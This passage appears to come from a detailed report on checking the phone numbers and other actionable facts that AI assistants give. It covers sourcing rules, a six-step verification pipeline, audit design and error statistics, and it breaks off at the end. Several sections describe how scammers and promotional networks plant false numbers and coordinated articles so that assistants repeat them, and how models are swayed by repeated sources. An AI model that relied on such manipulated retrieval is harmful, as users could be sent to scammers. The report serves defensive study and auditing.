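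Google's statements about AI Overviews have mostly concerned when to show one. In May 2024, after the feature produced some widely mocked answers, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that the company had launched "additional triggering refinements" for health. Triggering decides whether a search produces an overview, so these refinements don't specify which source a dose needs once an overview appears. Raters now have examples for AI Overviews too, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). Google doesn't seem to have made a comparable public commitment on customer service numbers.

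### Fixed rules and judgement

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement, but they describe three situations where clear rules make more sense, and directly actionable facts fit all three. The first is when "the costs of errors are severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical", as they are for doses and bank numbers. The second is when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, and models' stated confidence has proved a poor guide to whether they are right. The third is when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Scammers who plant false numbers on university websites are already exploiting a system that weighs sources flexibly.

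The main argument against rules is that they fail in cases nobody foresaw, such as a request for the website of a brand that no longer has one. Askell and colleagues add that a model trained to recommend professional help even when it isn't useful may conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave worse in other situations.

That concern is weaker for a rule that makes answers more accurate than for one that makes them less helpful. A receptionist who looks up a number instead of guessing isn't being defensive. The developer can also explain the rule to the model, as Anthropic tries to do with its own rules, and enforce part of it in software outside the model.

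Rules and judgement can also cover different parts of the same answer. A rule can fix which source the model accepts and what it falls back on, because improvising there rarely improves the answer and can help scammers a lot. The model still has to use judgement to work out which branch of the bank the user needs, whether they are about to dial the number or are writing a story, and what to ask a worried parent first. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues similarly for mixing kinds of guidance, because different parts of a model's behaviour need different handling.

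It is harder to decide how strict the rule should be. Anthropic values fixed rules for being "predictable, transparent, and testable", but reserves its absolute ones for some especially high-stakes behaviour. A wrong phone number for a bank is too ordinary a mistake for an absolute rule, but too harmful for a weak default. Checking the number should be a default that users have to waive explicitly, and a child's dose needs a firmer rule than a restaurant's number.

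A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published standards, with the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with its Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Neither result is specific to phone numbers. But if a model followed a sourcing rule for bank phone numbers 87% of the time, and 5% of its answers were wrong when it didn't, about 0.65% of all its bank numbers would be wrong, eight times the 0.08% allowed in the earlier example.

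Good examples would help a model apply the rule to cases its wording doesn't cover. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A sourcing rule could easily have the same fault. An example in which an assistant rejects a phone number from an anonymous forum would teach very little. Harder cases would be more useful, such as an airline whose own contact page lists a number that no longer works, a hotel group with a dozen genuine numbers, and a parent who has thrown away the medicine's box.

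## How an answer can be checked before the user sees it

A sourcing rule protects users only if the assistant applies it before showing the answer. For a phone number, ordinary software can do much of the checking by holding back the draft while it compares the number with the one on the bank's own page.

Suppose a user mentions that they bank with Calder Bank, a made-up British bank, and later in the conversation asks, "What is my bank's phone number?" The assistant drafts an answer with a number in it. The check below has six steps. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole sequence on phone numbers.

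| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Find the item | The draft, including its links | Each phone number and the words around it |
| Identify the organisation | The bank's name, the user's country and the conversation | One company, or a question for the user |
| Establish the domain | The company | Its web domain, from a register or a stored record |
| Fetch the page | The domain | Today's contact page, with the label beside each number |
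| Compare | The draft's number and the page's numbers | A match, a mismatch or no result |
| Decide | The result of the comparison | A number, a referral or a plain statement that there is none |

### From the draft to the right bank

Software can find most phone numbers by looking for strings of digits of a plausible length. It will sometimes pick up an account number by mistake, which does little harm. Missing a phone number is worse because it then reaches the user unchecked. A search for digits can miss numbers partly spelled in letters, such as the one Seer Interactive got from an AI Overview for the hotel group IHG. A "call" button can also dial a different number from the one printed on it, so the software has to check the link as well as the text.

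A safer design is to stop the model from writing phone numbers itself. The model leaves a blank for "Calder Bank, personal customers, UK", and the software fills in the number from the page it has checked. A final scan then removes any phone number that the software didn't insert.

The next step is to work out which company the user means. Many American banks are called First National Bank or something close to it, and Calder Bank might have an unrelated neighbour called Calder Building Society. A number can be genuine, current and on an official page but belong to the wrong company. In *WRONG INFO ON AN AI GENERATED GOOGLE SEARCH*, a May 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, Millsaps (2026) complained that an AI-generated search result gave their business's number for an organisation in another state. Millsaps doesn't explain how the mix-up happened.

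The user's location helps identify the right company but can mislead. A British customer on holiday in Spain still needs their British bank's number, in the form that works from abroad. If two companies are still possible, the assistant should ask which one the user means.

### Finding the real domain

To find the bank's website, the assistant needs a starting point that search results can't change. Trusting the top result would be circular, because scammers can plant pages there too. The assistant can start from a regulator's register instead. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority publishes contact details for the firms it authorises, and the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, lists insured banks with their web addresses. For companies that scammers often impersonate, a developer could also keep its own table of domains and have people review every change.

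The software can't rely on the site's claim to be official, or on the browser's padlock, which shows that the connection to a domain is secure but not that the domain belongs to the bank. It also has to compare domains character by character, because a fake one can contain a letter from another alphabet that looks the same on screen.

This step fails when the register is out of date after a merger, or when a banking app trades under one name and holds its licence under another. Most shops and airlines aren't in any register that lists their websites. If the assistant can't establish the domain, it shouldn't guess. For a bank, it can suggest calling the number on the back of the card.

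An organisation that runs an assistant for questions about itself can skip most of this, because it already knows which pages are its own. The Government of Canada (2025) tested an assistant that gives users a link to a government page where they can check the answer. Experts scored its answers to 800 trial questions and found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French. The questions covered much more than contact details, so these results don't give an error rate for phone numbers. They do suggest that knowing the right website isn't enough to bring accuracy close to the 99.92% in the earlier bank example.

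### When the official site shows a false number

The software now opens the bank's contact page and records each number with its label, such as "lost cards" or "business customers". Some pages block automated visitors or hide the numbers behind a menu. A saved copy would load reliably but might be out of date.

It is more worrying when a scammer's number appears on a company's genuine site. Malwarebytes' *Scammers hijack websites of Bank of America, Netflix, Microsoft, and more* (2025) describes search advertisements that led to the real help pages of these companies and of Apple, Facebook, HP and PayPal. The scammers had put their number in the link as a search term, so the site's own search page displayed it while the browser showed the correct address. The scam was hardest to recognise on Apple's site, because it looked as though Apple had found no results and was suggesting a call.

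The company's contact page hadn't changed, and only people who followed the scammer's link saw the false number. An assistant that opened the link from the advertisement and checked only the domain would have accepted that number. Opening the contact page at a stored address would have avoided this. The software should also discard anything that follows the page's basic address in a link, and ignore numbers in search results, comments and other places where outsiders can add text.

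That wouldn't help if a criminal edited the contact page itself. A record of earlier versions would at least reveal a sudden change. But a bank can have a good reason to change its number, so the software should look for the new one in a second official record, such as the regulator's register, before using it.

### Comparing the digits

The same phone number can appear in several forms. For example, (020) 7946 0018, a British number reserved for fiction, is the same as +44 20 7946 0018. The software removes spaces and brackets, turns any letters into the digits on the same keys, replaces the first zero with the country code, and gets +442079460018 for both. It can then require every digit to match.

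Scammers can disguise a number with digits from another script, a letter O in place of a zero, or invisible characters between the digits. The disguised number can get past a blocklist of known scam numbers because it no longer looks like the one on the list. These tricks are much less useful against a comparison with the bank's page, because a number the software doesn't recognise won't match anything there. They can still hide the number from the first step, when the software searches the draft, so it should convert unusual characters before that search.

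If the page has several valid phone numbers, the check also has to confirm that the label beside the matched number fits the request. Otherwise, a personal customer could be given the business line, which is a real number but may be no use to them. A language model is better suited to judging whether the label fits than a fixed rule.

### State it, refer the user or withhold it

If the number matches the one on the page and the label fits, the assistant can give the number and say where it came from. If the number doesn't match, the assistant should usually replace it with the right one from the page. If the page won't load, the assistant should link to it and give no number. If two lines seem equally suitable, it can give both with their labels.

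Some companies have no customer phone line. The Indian food-delivery company Swiggy tells customers on its website that it has no customer care numbers and warns them about fakes. Tech Edition (2025) found that an answer from Google's AI Mode listed phone numbers for Swiggy, even though it also included the information that Swiggy mainly handles problems in its app. One number was for businesses joining the service, and two were in no official directory. A 65-year-old man had lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a Swiggy call centre.

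A system that treats every missing phone number as a failed search will keep looking until it finds one, so it needs to accept "this company has no phone line" as an answer. The company's own statement is good evidence for that, but the absence of a number from one page is not, since the company may list it somewhere else.

### Why five agreeing pages can count as one

When there is no official page, it is tempting to look for agreement between other pages. Suppose a page is six times likelier to list a number if it is genuine than if it is false. Each independent page then multiplies the odds that the number is genuine by six, so five of them give

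odds after = odds before × 6⁵ = odds before × 7,776

Starting from even odds, the number is now 99.99% likely to be genuine, which is enough even for a bank. But if one campaign made all five pages, the other four add nothing and the odds rise only to 6 to 1, so about one such number in seven would be false.

The assistant usually can't tell whether several pages list the same number independently or because someone planted it, and even a small chance of planting makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each page lists a genuine number 60% of the time and a particular false one 10% of the time. Five independent pages would all list the genuine number 7.8% of the time and the false one 0.001% of the time, so their agreement would raise the odds that the number is genuine by a factor of 7,776. If a false number also has a 1% chance of having been planted on all five pages, the odds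 rise by a factor of only about 7.8 (7.8% divided by 1.001%).

Agreement among more pages can be weaker evidence that a number is genuine. Real directories contain gaps and old entries, so ten pages would all list a genuine number only 0.6% of the time. If the chance of a campaign covering all ten is still 1%, perfect agreement makes the number less likely to be genuine than it was before the search. These percentages are invented, but the problem is general because a campaign can produce agreement more easily than honest directories can.

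In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a real network of accounts that published promotional articles on three Chinese platforms for paying clients, so that assistants would repeat them. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts posted 1,185 articles under 716 different titles, so removing articles with identical titles would still have left hundreds of apparent sources for the same advertisement. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant to rank road bikes, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had titles that mentioned the brand or a ranking that the network had promoted.

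Across nine assistants, 4.5% to 20% of the retrievable cited pages came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. The 20% figure includes some genuine coverage of the clients.

The accounts could be identified by their behaviour. Fixed pairs of accounts copied each other's articles across platforms, typically within 32 minutes, and accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks far more often than chance would explain. In a hand-labelled sample, 92.3% of the accounts the researchers' rule flagged belonged to the network, and the rule flagged 92.3% of the network's accounts. The rule depended on months of posting history, which an assistant reading five search results doesn't have.

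The network promoted products instead of phone numbers. But Tang and colleagues also found accounts that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines, and excluded them as a separate operation. The scammers that ZeroFox investigated also copied their content from site to site and phrased their pages as questions.

### Language models also fall for repetition

If the software passes all the copies to a language model, the model may treat them as extra evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. With one source on each side, most models chose a government agency's version over a social media user's. When the social media version appeared twice, all 13 switched to it, even when both copies came from the same user.

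Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference. Retraining one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2%. These were older models that had to choose an answer without reasoning or searching, so current assistants may do better.

The experiment also suggests a simpler fix, in which software groups copies together before the model reads them. When the researchers merged two agreeing social media sources into one table with both names on it, the models still preferred the government source. Schuster and colleagues caution that grouping would be harder with real web pages, because copies aren't always identical.

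### Comparing the methods

Matching a phone number against the official page, the central step of the six, is one of several ways to check it. The methods differ mainly in which errors they miss.

| Method | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official-page match | Invented, outdated and planted numbers | Needs the right domain and a page that lists the number |
| Register | Fake domains and unlicensed firms | Covers few kinds of business |
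| Blocklist | Known scam numbers | Misses new scam numbers and honest mistakes |
| Domain-reputation score | Throwaway websites | Passes planted pages on respected sites |
| Second model | Answers that don't fit their source | Can accept a planted source |
| Data supplied by companies | Wrong numbers for companies that take part | Someone has to confirm who supplied the data |

Blocklists get some of their numbers from volunteers. In *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who pose as victims to waste tech-support scammers' time. Many of these volunteers mainly want to collect evidence and report it. Two of the forums where the researchers recruited them have tens of thousands of members. Scammers change numbers quickly, so a blocklist is always out of date, but it is still worth having as a last filter because checking it takes almost no effort.

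Reputation scores can push the right page down the results. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system for health information that multiplies a page's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source. Government pages get 0.90, organisations' reports 0.70 and pages written by users 0.40. If the system classed a bank's contact page as an organisation's report, the page could score at most 0.70. A scammer's PDF on a government site with a similarity of 0.78 would rank above it. Scammers who phrase their pages as users' questions are probably trying to raise that similarity.

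*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) proposes raising or lowering a source's score according to users' feedback. That could work for ordinary questions, where users notice mistakes. It is less promising for scam phone numbers, because a traveller who overpays a polite impostor may report that the number worked. A university site could also build up an excellent score over several years before a scammer uploaded anything to it.

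Another defence screens the search results. The model in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) uses a library of past experience to decide which results to keep, which to use only as a fallback and which to remove as likely manipulation. Using a fallback is reasonable for a general question, but if an assistant has only a suspicious page for a bank's number, it should give a referral instead. The model judges each result by its text, and a planted support page can read like a real one. Tang and colleagues concluded that defences based on content are insufficient against coordinated posting and that platforms need to examine the accounts involved.

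Companies could make their phone numbers easier to check by publishing them in a standard format at a fixed place on their own domain, with each number labelled by country and department. The labels matter because a bank's head-office number is little help to a customer who has lost a card. An assistant would still have to find the right domain first. If companies instead sent their numbers directly to the assistant's developer, impostors could try to submit false ones.

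### How accurate a second model is

Asking another model whether a source supports the answer is the most studied of these methods. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a three-model system on 29,320 claims, each paired with a document. It accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 79.5%, about the same as that of the best published single model. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system.

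If those rates applied to phone numbers and 5% of drafts were wrong, about 1.4% of the numbers that passed would still be wrong, compared with the 0.08% allowed in the earlier bank example. For a fifth of the claims, two of the models agreed with high enough confidence that the system didn't use the third. Its verdicts on those claims were right 98.7% of the time, which is still not accurate enough for the bank example.

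One of the system's fixed rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. It wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Numbers in prose are hard to compare because the same amount can be written in different ways, such as "about a third" and "34%". Phone numbers should be much easier to compare once they are in the same format.

Hobbs and Hinson's system also counts evidence with a shared origin only once, as the five-page calculation requires. But the benchmark supplied one text for each claim, and the researchers had switched off searching and the weighing of several sources, so the result doesn't show whether the system can recognise copies.

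Models do worse when they have to recognise a scam from its wording. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, asked nine older models to classify 2,742 messages as scam, clean or uncertain. The best were right about 65% of the time, and combining models didn't help. Adding a reputation verdict for each web address made little difference to one of the better models and reduced another's accuracy from 57% to 36%.

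Better evidence can make such judgements more reliable. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) gave a model confirmed scam messages and company policies to compare with each new message. The model then flagged 3.5% of harmless messages, down from 17.2%. A bank's own list of phone numbers might similarly help a checker, but Chan and Chan didn't test contact details.

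### A closer test, on academic references

Checking an academic reference may be the nearest equivalent to checking a phone number. A small error can spoil either one, and databases hold records of genuine references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared several kinds of checker on genuine references and on false ones, some invented and some with wrong details.

| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged |
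|---|---|---|
| Looks up the reference's ID code only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without lookups | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 without lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Fixed rules, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more false references but also flagged more genuine ones. It tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although none of the databases was complete. An assistant could make the same mistake by rejecting a phone number because it is missing from one of a bank's pages. The check therefore has to treat "not found" and "contradicted" as separate results.

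The last row supports the order of the six steps, in which fixed rules settle the clear cases and a model handles the rest. But Kim and colleagues developed their rule-based tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat the tool's results as an upper limit.

Without lookups, most models were worst at spotting titles that were wrong by a word or two and author lists taken from another paper. A phone number with one wrong digit is a similarly small error, and software can catch it by comparing every character with the real one. GPT-5.1 also wrongly flagged 75.9% of genuine references to newer papers. A model that relied on memory might likewise reject a bank's new number just because it was unfamiliar.

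False alarms are a serious problem for academic publishers. If 2% of references are false, even the best independent checkers are right about only one in every six to ten references they flag, and each flag is an accusation against an author. A false alarm about a phone number does less harm, because the user gets a link to the bank's contact page. An assistant can therefore be stricter than a publisher.

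### Delay and cost

The comparison takes almost no time. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), fixed rules checked a typical set of 14 claims against structured data in about 9 microseconds on one processor core. Loading the bank's page will take far longer than comparing the digits.

Model calls are slower. Most of the models in Kim and colleagues' test took between 1 and 10 seconds to judge a reference. Long documents take longer. The specialised checkers in *InFi-Check* (2026) needed 34 to 38 seconds for long claims about long documents. Leading general models needed about 50 seconds and cost three to six times as much. A contact page is short, so checking one should take a time closer to the lower end of this range.

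Splitting a claim into parts can also save money. *PremiseCheck* (2026) matched GPT-5.5's accuracy at about half the cost when checking comments from peer reviews. For a phone number, the parts might be the company, the country, the department and the digits, and only some of those need a model to check them.

Searching for a source can cost more than reading it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), web searches at $0.025 each made up about two-thirds of the cost of checking an article. At that price, one search for each of a million phone number questions would cost $25,000. If the assistant has already stored a bank's contact page, it doesn't need to search. It could also share one fresh copy of the page among everyone who asks within a few minutes.

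*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) proposes another way to save money: searching only when the model's confidence is low. This may suit general knowledge, but it works poorly for phone numbers, because a model can have high confidence in a number that a bank stopped using last month.

Some checks use less computation and no source. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a statistical scan that takes about 10 milliseconds per passage on an ordinary processor. It is less accurate than generating the answer another 5 to 20 times and looking for disagreement. That method scores only about 0.75, where chance would score 0.5. The scan might help decide which prose to check, but the system should still check a bank's phone number against the bank's official page, whatever the scan finds.

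### What has been tested on phone numbers

Only a few pieces of this evidence involve real contact details. Seer measured how often finished answers would fail a check against companies' customer service pages, but it didn't try this check with users. Malwarebytes, ZeroFox and Aurascape documented attacks with real scam numbers that a check would have to withstand, but they didn't measure how well any check works.

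The work on claim checking, source weighting and repetition used other material, such as news summaries, health information and fictional facts. Software developers have long had tools that put phone numbers into a standard format, and that step is probably the least risky. Choosing the right company and domain is much less certain, and every later step depends on it.

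## How to audit whether the stricter rules are followed

An auditor has to check whether the facts in an assistant's answers are right and whether the assistant got them from the sources its rules require, because an answer can pass one check and fail the other. If an assistant copies a bank's phone number from an old directory and the number still works, that customer reaches the bank, but another customer may get a scammer's number from a similar page.

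### Building the test

The auditor first needs an answer key. For phone numbers, someone opens each organisation's own contact page, records every number with its country and department, and saves a dated copy. The key should also include organisations without a phone line, for which the right answer is that there is no number. Seer Interactive's match rate ranged from 27% to 93% depending on the reference it used. Since companies change their numbers, the auditor should check the key again when the test ends.

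De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, built a key of this kind for US voting rules. They compiled it from official election sites before grading any answers, and included deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline.

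Auditors should choose the organisations from a register, because a list made from memory will be full of famous brands. Taking every fiftieth bank on the FDIC's list would include plenty of small ones. Auditors should also report results for large and small organisations separately. If small banks account for a tenth of the questions and the assistant gets 1% of their numbers wrong but makes no errors on large banks, the overall error rate is only 0.1%.

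Audit questions should be worded the way people ask them. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. An audit also needs some questions with a false premise, such as a request for the regional shops of a brand that has none, and some from users in other countries, because someone in Ireland can't use a crisis line meant for Ohio.

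The timing of an audit also matters. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week before the elections were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the Election Day share at more than 5%. A wrong polling date would therefore reach about ten times the share of conversations on the day when voters have the least time to recover from the error.

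A test can also go out of date while it is running. In February 2026, partway through States United's study, Google replaced many of its written election summaries with lists of links. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring, which would at least show when such a change happened.

Developers may also react to the test itself. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how *The Washington Post* requested guides for an address in every US county. After the newspaper contacted the companies, Amazon stopped its Alexa assistant from making voter guides, and ChatGPT's responses to such requests seemed to change too. Voters may benefit from that, but the same questions can no longer measure how the assistants behave when their developers don't know about the test. An auditor should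 keep some questions unpublished for the next round.

### Four measures

No single percentage can describe how well an assistant follows a sourcing rule. Suppose an auditor asks for the phone numbers of 1,000 banks, and the answer key has a suitable number for 940 of them. The assistant states a number for 800 of those 940 and gives a referral or no answer for the other 140. It correctly gives no number for the remaining 60 banks.

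| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong numbers ÷ numbers stated | 8 of 800, or 1% |
| Severity-weighted error rate | Total harm weight of the errors ÷ numbers stated | Depends on which 8 were wrong |
| Needless refusals | Confirmable numbers withheld ÷ confirmable numbers | 140 of 940, or 15% |
| Compliance with the sourcing rule | Numbers taken from the bank's own page ÷ numbers stated | 720 of 800, or 90% |

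The auditor should calculate each measure separately for phone numbers, login addresses, doses and other kinds of fact. In a combined figure, good results on opening hours could hide poor results on doses.

The first and third measures need to appear together, because an assistant can avoid errors by saying little. In the *Post*'s test, the chatbots failed to name a congressional district in 48% of the guides, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so about 11% of all guides gave a wrong district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but Schaul and Duncan say this is because they usually gave no district.

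Weighting mistakes by severity keeps a harmless one from counting as much as a ruinous one. Suppose a dead phone line counts as 1 and a scammer's number as 5,000. An assistant that gives 20 dead lines in 1,000 answers has a weighted rate of 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02. One that gives four dead lines and one scammer's number in 1,000 answers has a rate of 5,004 ÷ 1,000, or about 5. The second assistant's mistakes carry about 250 times as much potential harm, even though it made only a quarter as many.

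The weighted rate is also unstable, since it depends almost entirely on one answer. In another 1,000 answers, the second assistant might give no scam numbers and score better than the first. Auditors should therefore publish the number of errors at each severity level alongside the weighted rate, and set the weights before anyone sees the results.

The compliance measure flags correct answers that the assistant reached in a risky way. Suppose that 6 of the 8 errors in the example were among the 80 numbers that didn't come from the bank's own page. The error rate for those 80 would be 7.5%, compared with 0.3% for the numbers that did come from it, as the rule requires. An auditor who counted only errors would miss the other 74 numbers that broke the rule but were correct.

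There was a similar gap between accuracy and sourcing in the second round of the States United study. None of ChatGPT's answers contained a verifiable error, but only 39.4% mentioned the state's official election site. The share was much higher, 88.2%, for the question about the nearest polling place, presumably because ChatGPT didn't know the user's address and had to send them elsewhere.

An answer can also become correct while its source remains poor. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a small website, largely written by AI, that had the district wrong. The site's owner, who told the *Post* "I'm just a guy with a laptop", has since fixed the page. ChatGPT might now answer the same question correctly, but a site run by one man is still a poor source for a congressional district.

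Outsiders can measure compliance only roughly. They can check that an answer links to a bank's contact page and that the phone number it gives was there on the day of the test, but the model may have recalled the number and found the link afterwards. The developer's records can show whether the software opened the page first. An outsider could also work with a bank that is about to change its number and will keep both lines open during the change. An assistant that reads the bank's page will give the new number as soon as the page is updated, while one that relies on memory or directories will probably keep giving the old one for a while.

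### How many answers are enough

A test without any errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n independent answers with no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the auditor needs enough answers to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For an error limit of 0.1%, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. One error raises the requirement to about 4,740 answers, and two raise it to about 6,300. The auditor should choose the number of answers in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad assistant.

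The answers also have to be independent, and repeated questions about one brand usually aren't. If an assistant has learned an old number for a hotel, it may repeat the mistake in most of its answers about that hotel. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one answer about a brand gives no clue to the next and 1 if all the answers about a brand are right or wrong together. With m answers for each brand, the total is worth about

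independent answers = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 30 repeats on each of 100 brands, with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 194 independent ones. Collecting 3,000 answers from more brands, with fewer repeats of each, would be much more informative.

| Brands | Repeats on each | Worth in independent answers | Highest error rate consistent with no errors |
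|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 30 | 194 | 1.5% |

With this correlation, even a million repeats on 100 brands would give no more information than 200 independent answers. Some repeats are still necessary to catch mistakes that an assistant makes only occasionally and to estimate the correlation. If a test finds no errors, the auditor has to get that estimate from an earlier test or a group of harder questions.

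Correcting for correlation between answers to the same question makes some published results less impressive. States United found no errors in its second round of 402 answers, but at least 79 of those were lists of links with no statement to check. If the other 323 were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.9%. But they came from only about 30 questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 323 would be worth about 55 independent answers, and the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. States United warns that its result applies only to the questions, states and weeks it tested.

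Podqi's shopping test has the same weakness. Antipov reports a total of 6,795 answers. The test covered 151 brands, so there were 45 answers per brand, or 15 per assistant if the assistants shared the questions equally. If answers about the same brand had a correlation of 0.5, Gemini's 4% rate of risky sites would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if every answer were independent. The actual correlation could be higher or lower.

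Model rankings need similar care. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, against 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each figure rests on 150 answers, so the five-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, even if the answers are uncorrelated. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once and describe differences between models as indicative.

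### The test on voting logistics

One of the largest recent audits of directly actionable facts took place before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Dewey Digital, a consultancy, ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. By late October, the firm had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Most of the questions were about candidates in 63 close races, but some were about how, when and where to vote.

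In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The second figure works as a simple severity-weighted rate that counts harmful errors as 1 and the rest as 0.

| Assistant | Voting answers that were wrong or outdated |
|---|---|
| Claude | 1 in 3 |
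| Copilot | 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT | 1 in 10 |

The announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, so the total of 151,872 doesn't show how precise these rates are. If answers within each of the 63 groups of questions had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would be worth at most 126 independent answers for each assistant. With 126, the gap between Claude and ChatGPT would still be far too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between Claude and Copilot would not.

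The test also shows why auditors should measure refusals separately. For questions in Spanish, 32% of the voting results were a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. A voter who reads only Spanish could therefore get no answer, or be referred to a page they can't read, and neither failure would raise the error rate.

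### Developer interface or finished product

McQue reported for NPR that Anthropic objected to part of the method, saying some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. This interface, or API, lets other software send questions to the model directly. It is convenient for collecting thousands of answers, but it can bypass instructions, filters and notices that the company adds to its own app.

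The objection is plausible because a test through the API could miss two sources of voting information that users see. Claude's app shows a banner under election questions that sends users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service run by Democracy Works, and Anthropic had recently arranged for official voting information from the same organisation to appear in conversations on Claude.ai. Election researchers have known about the problem for years. A Las Vegas Sun article about a January 2024 test acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, and de la Fuente and colleagues list this as a limit of their own study.

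The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's web interface. If so, the missing safeguards don't explain most of the errors. To settle this, it would have to publish the error rates for the same questions asked through the API and the web interface on the same days. If the true error rates were 33% through the API and 20% through the web interface, about 180 independent answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

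A banner wouldn't necessarily change the error rate, because it appears next to the answer and doesn't correct the wrong date. An auditor should record the answer's text and the banner separately.

An audit of what the public sees must give priority to the finished product, but testing it is slow. De la Fuente and colleagues had to type 400 questions into Meta's assistant by hand and reset its memory after each one. A practical compromise is to run most of the test through the API and repeat a random part of it in the app. The API results also matter because other companies build assistants on the same models. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, may have none of the safeguards in the developer's own app.

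### "Out of scope" and "not reproducible"

Neither Google nor OpenAI accepted the Dark Sourcery researchers' reports of scammers' phone numbers in AI answers. According to Globes, Google called the problem "out of scope" for its security reward programme, and OpenAI closed the report it received as "not reproducible".

Google's position is defensible as a decision about what to pay for. Bug bounty programmes traditionally reward people for finding ways to break into a company's systems, and the scammers hadn't broken into Google's. Paying for every wrong answer would also attract a flood of submissions. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting some reports to a different reward programme after invalid, AI-generated ones overwhelmed its reviewers. But the ruling doesn't settle which team at Google should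 deal with a false support line.

Auditors can answer OpenAI's objection by measuring error rates, which can be reproduced within a margin even when a single response can't be. If a false number appears in one of every 500 answers to a question, an auditor has to ask the question about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the false number at least once.

Suppose the researchers report that a question produced the false number 10 times in 5,000 new conversations. OpenAI could ask the same question in 5,000 new conversations and should usually find the number between 2 and 20 times. If it never appeared, something most likely changed, such as the removal of a planted page. A good report should therefore include the exact question, the product, the date, the user's country, the number of attempts and copies of the pages cited.

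Within the limits of its privacy rules, OpenAI could search recent answers for the reported digits and count how often they appeared. That would give the rate for real users, which no outsider can measure, and OpenAI may then not need to reproduce the answer.

### Where people can report a wrong fact

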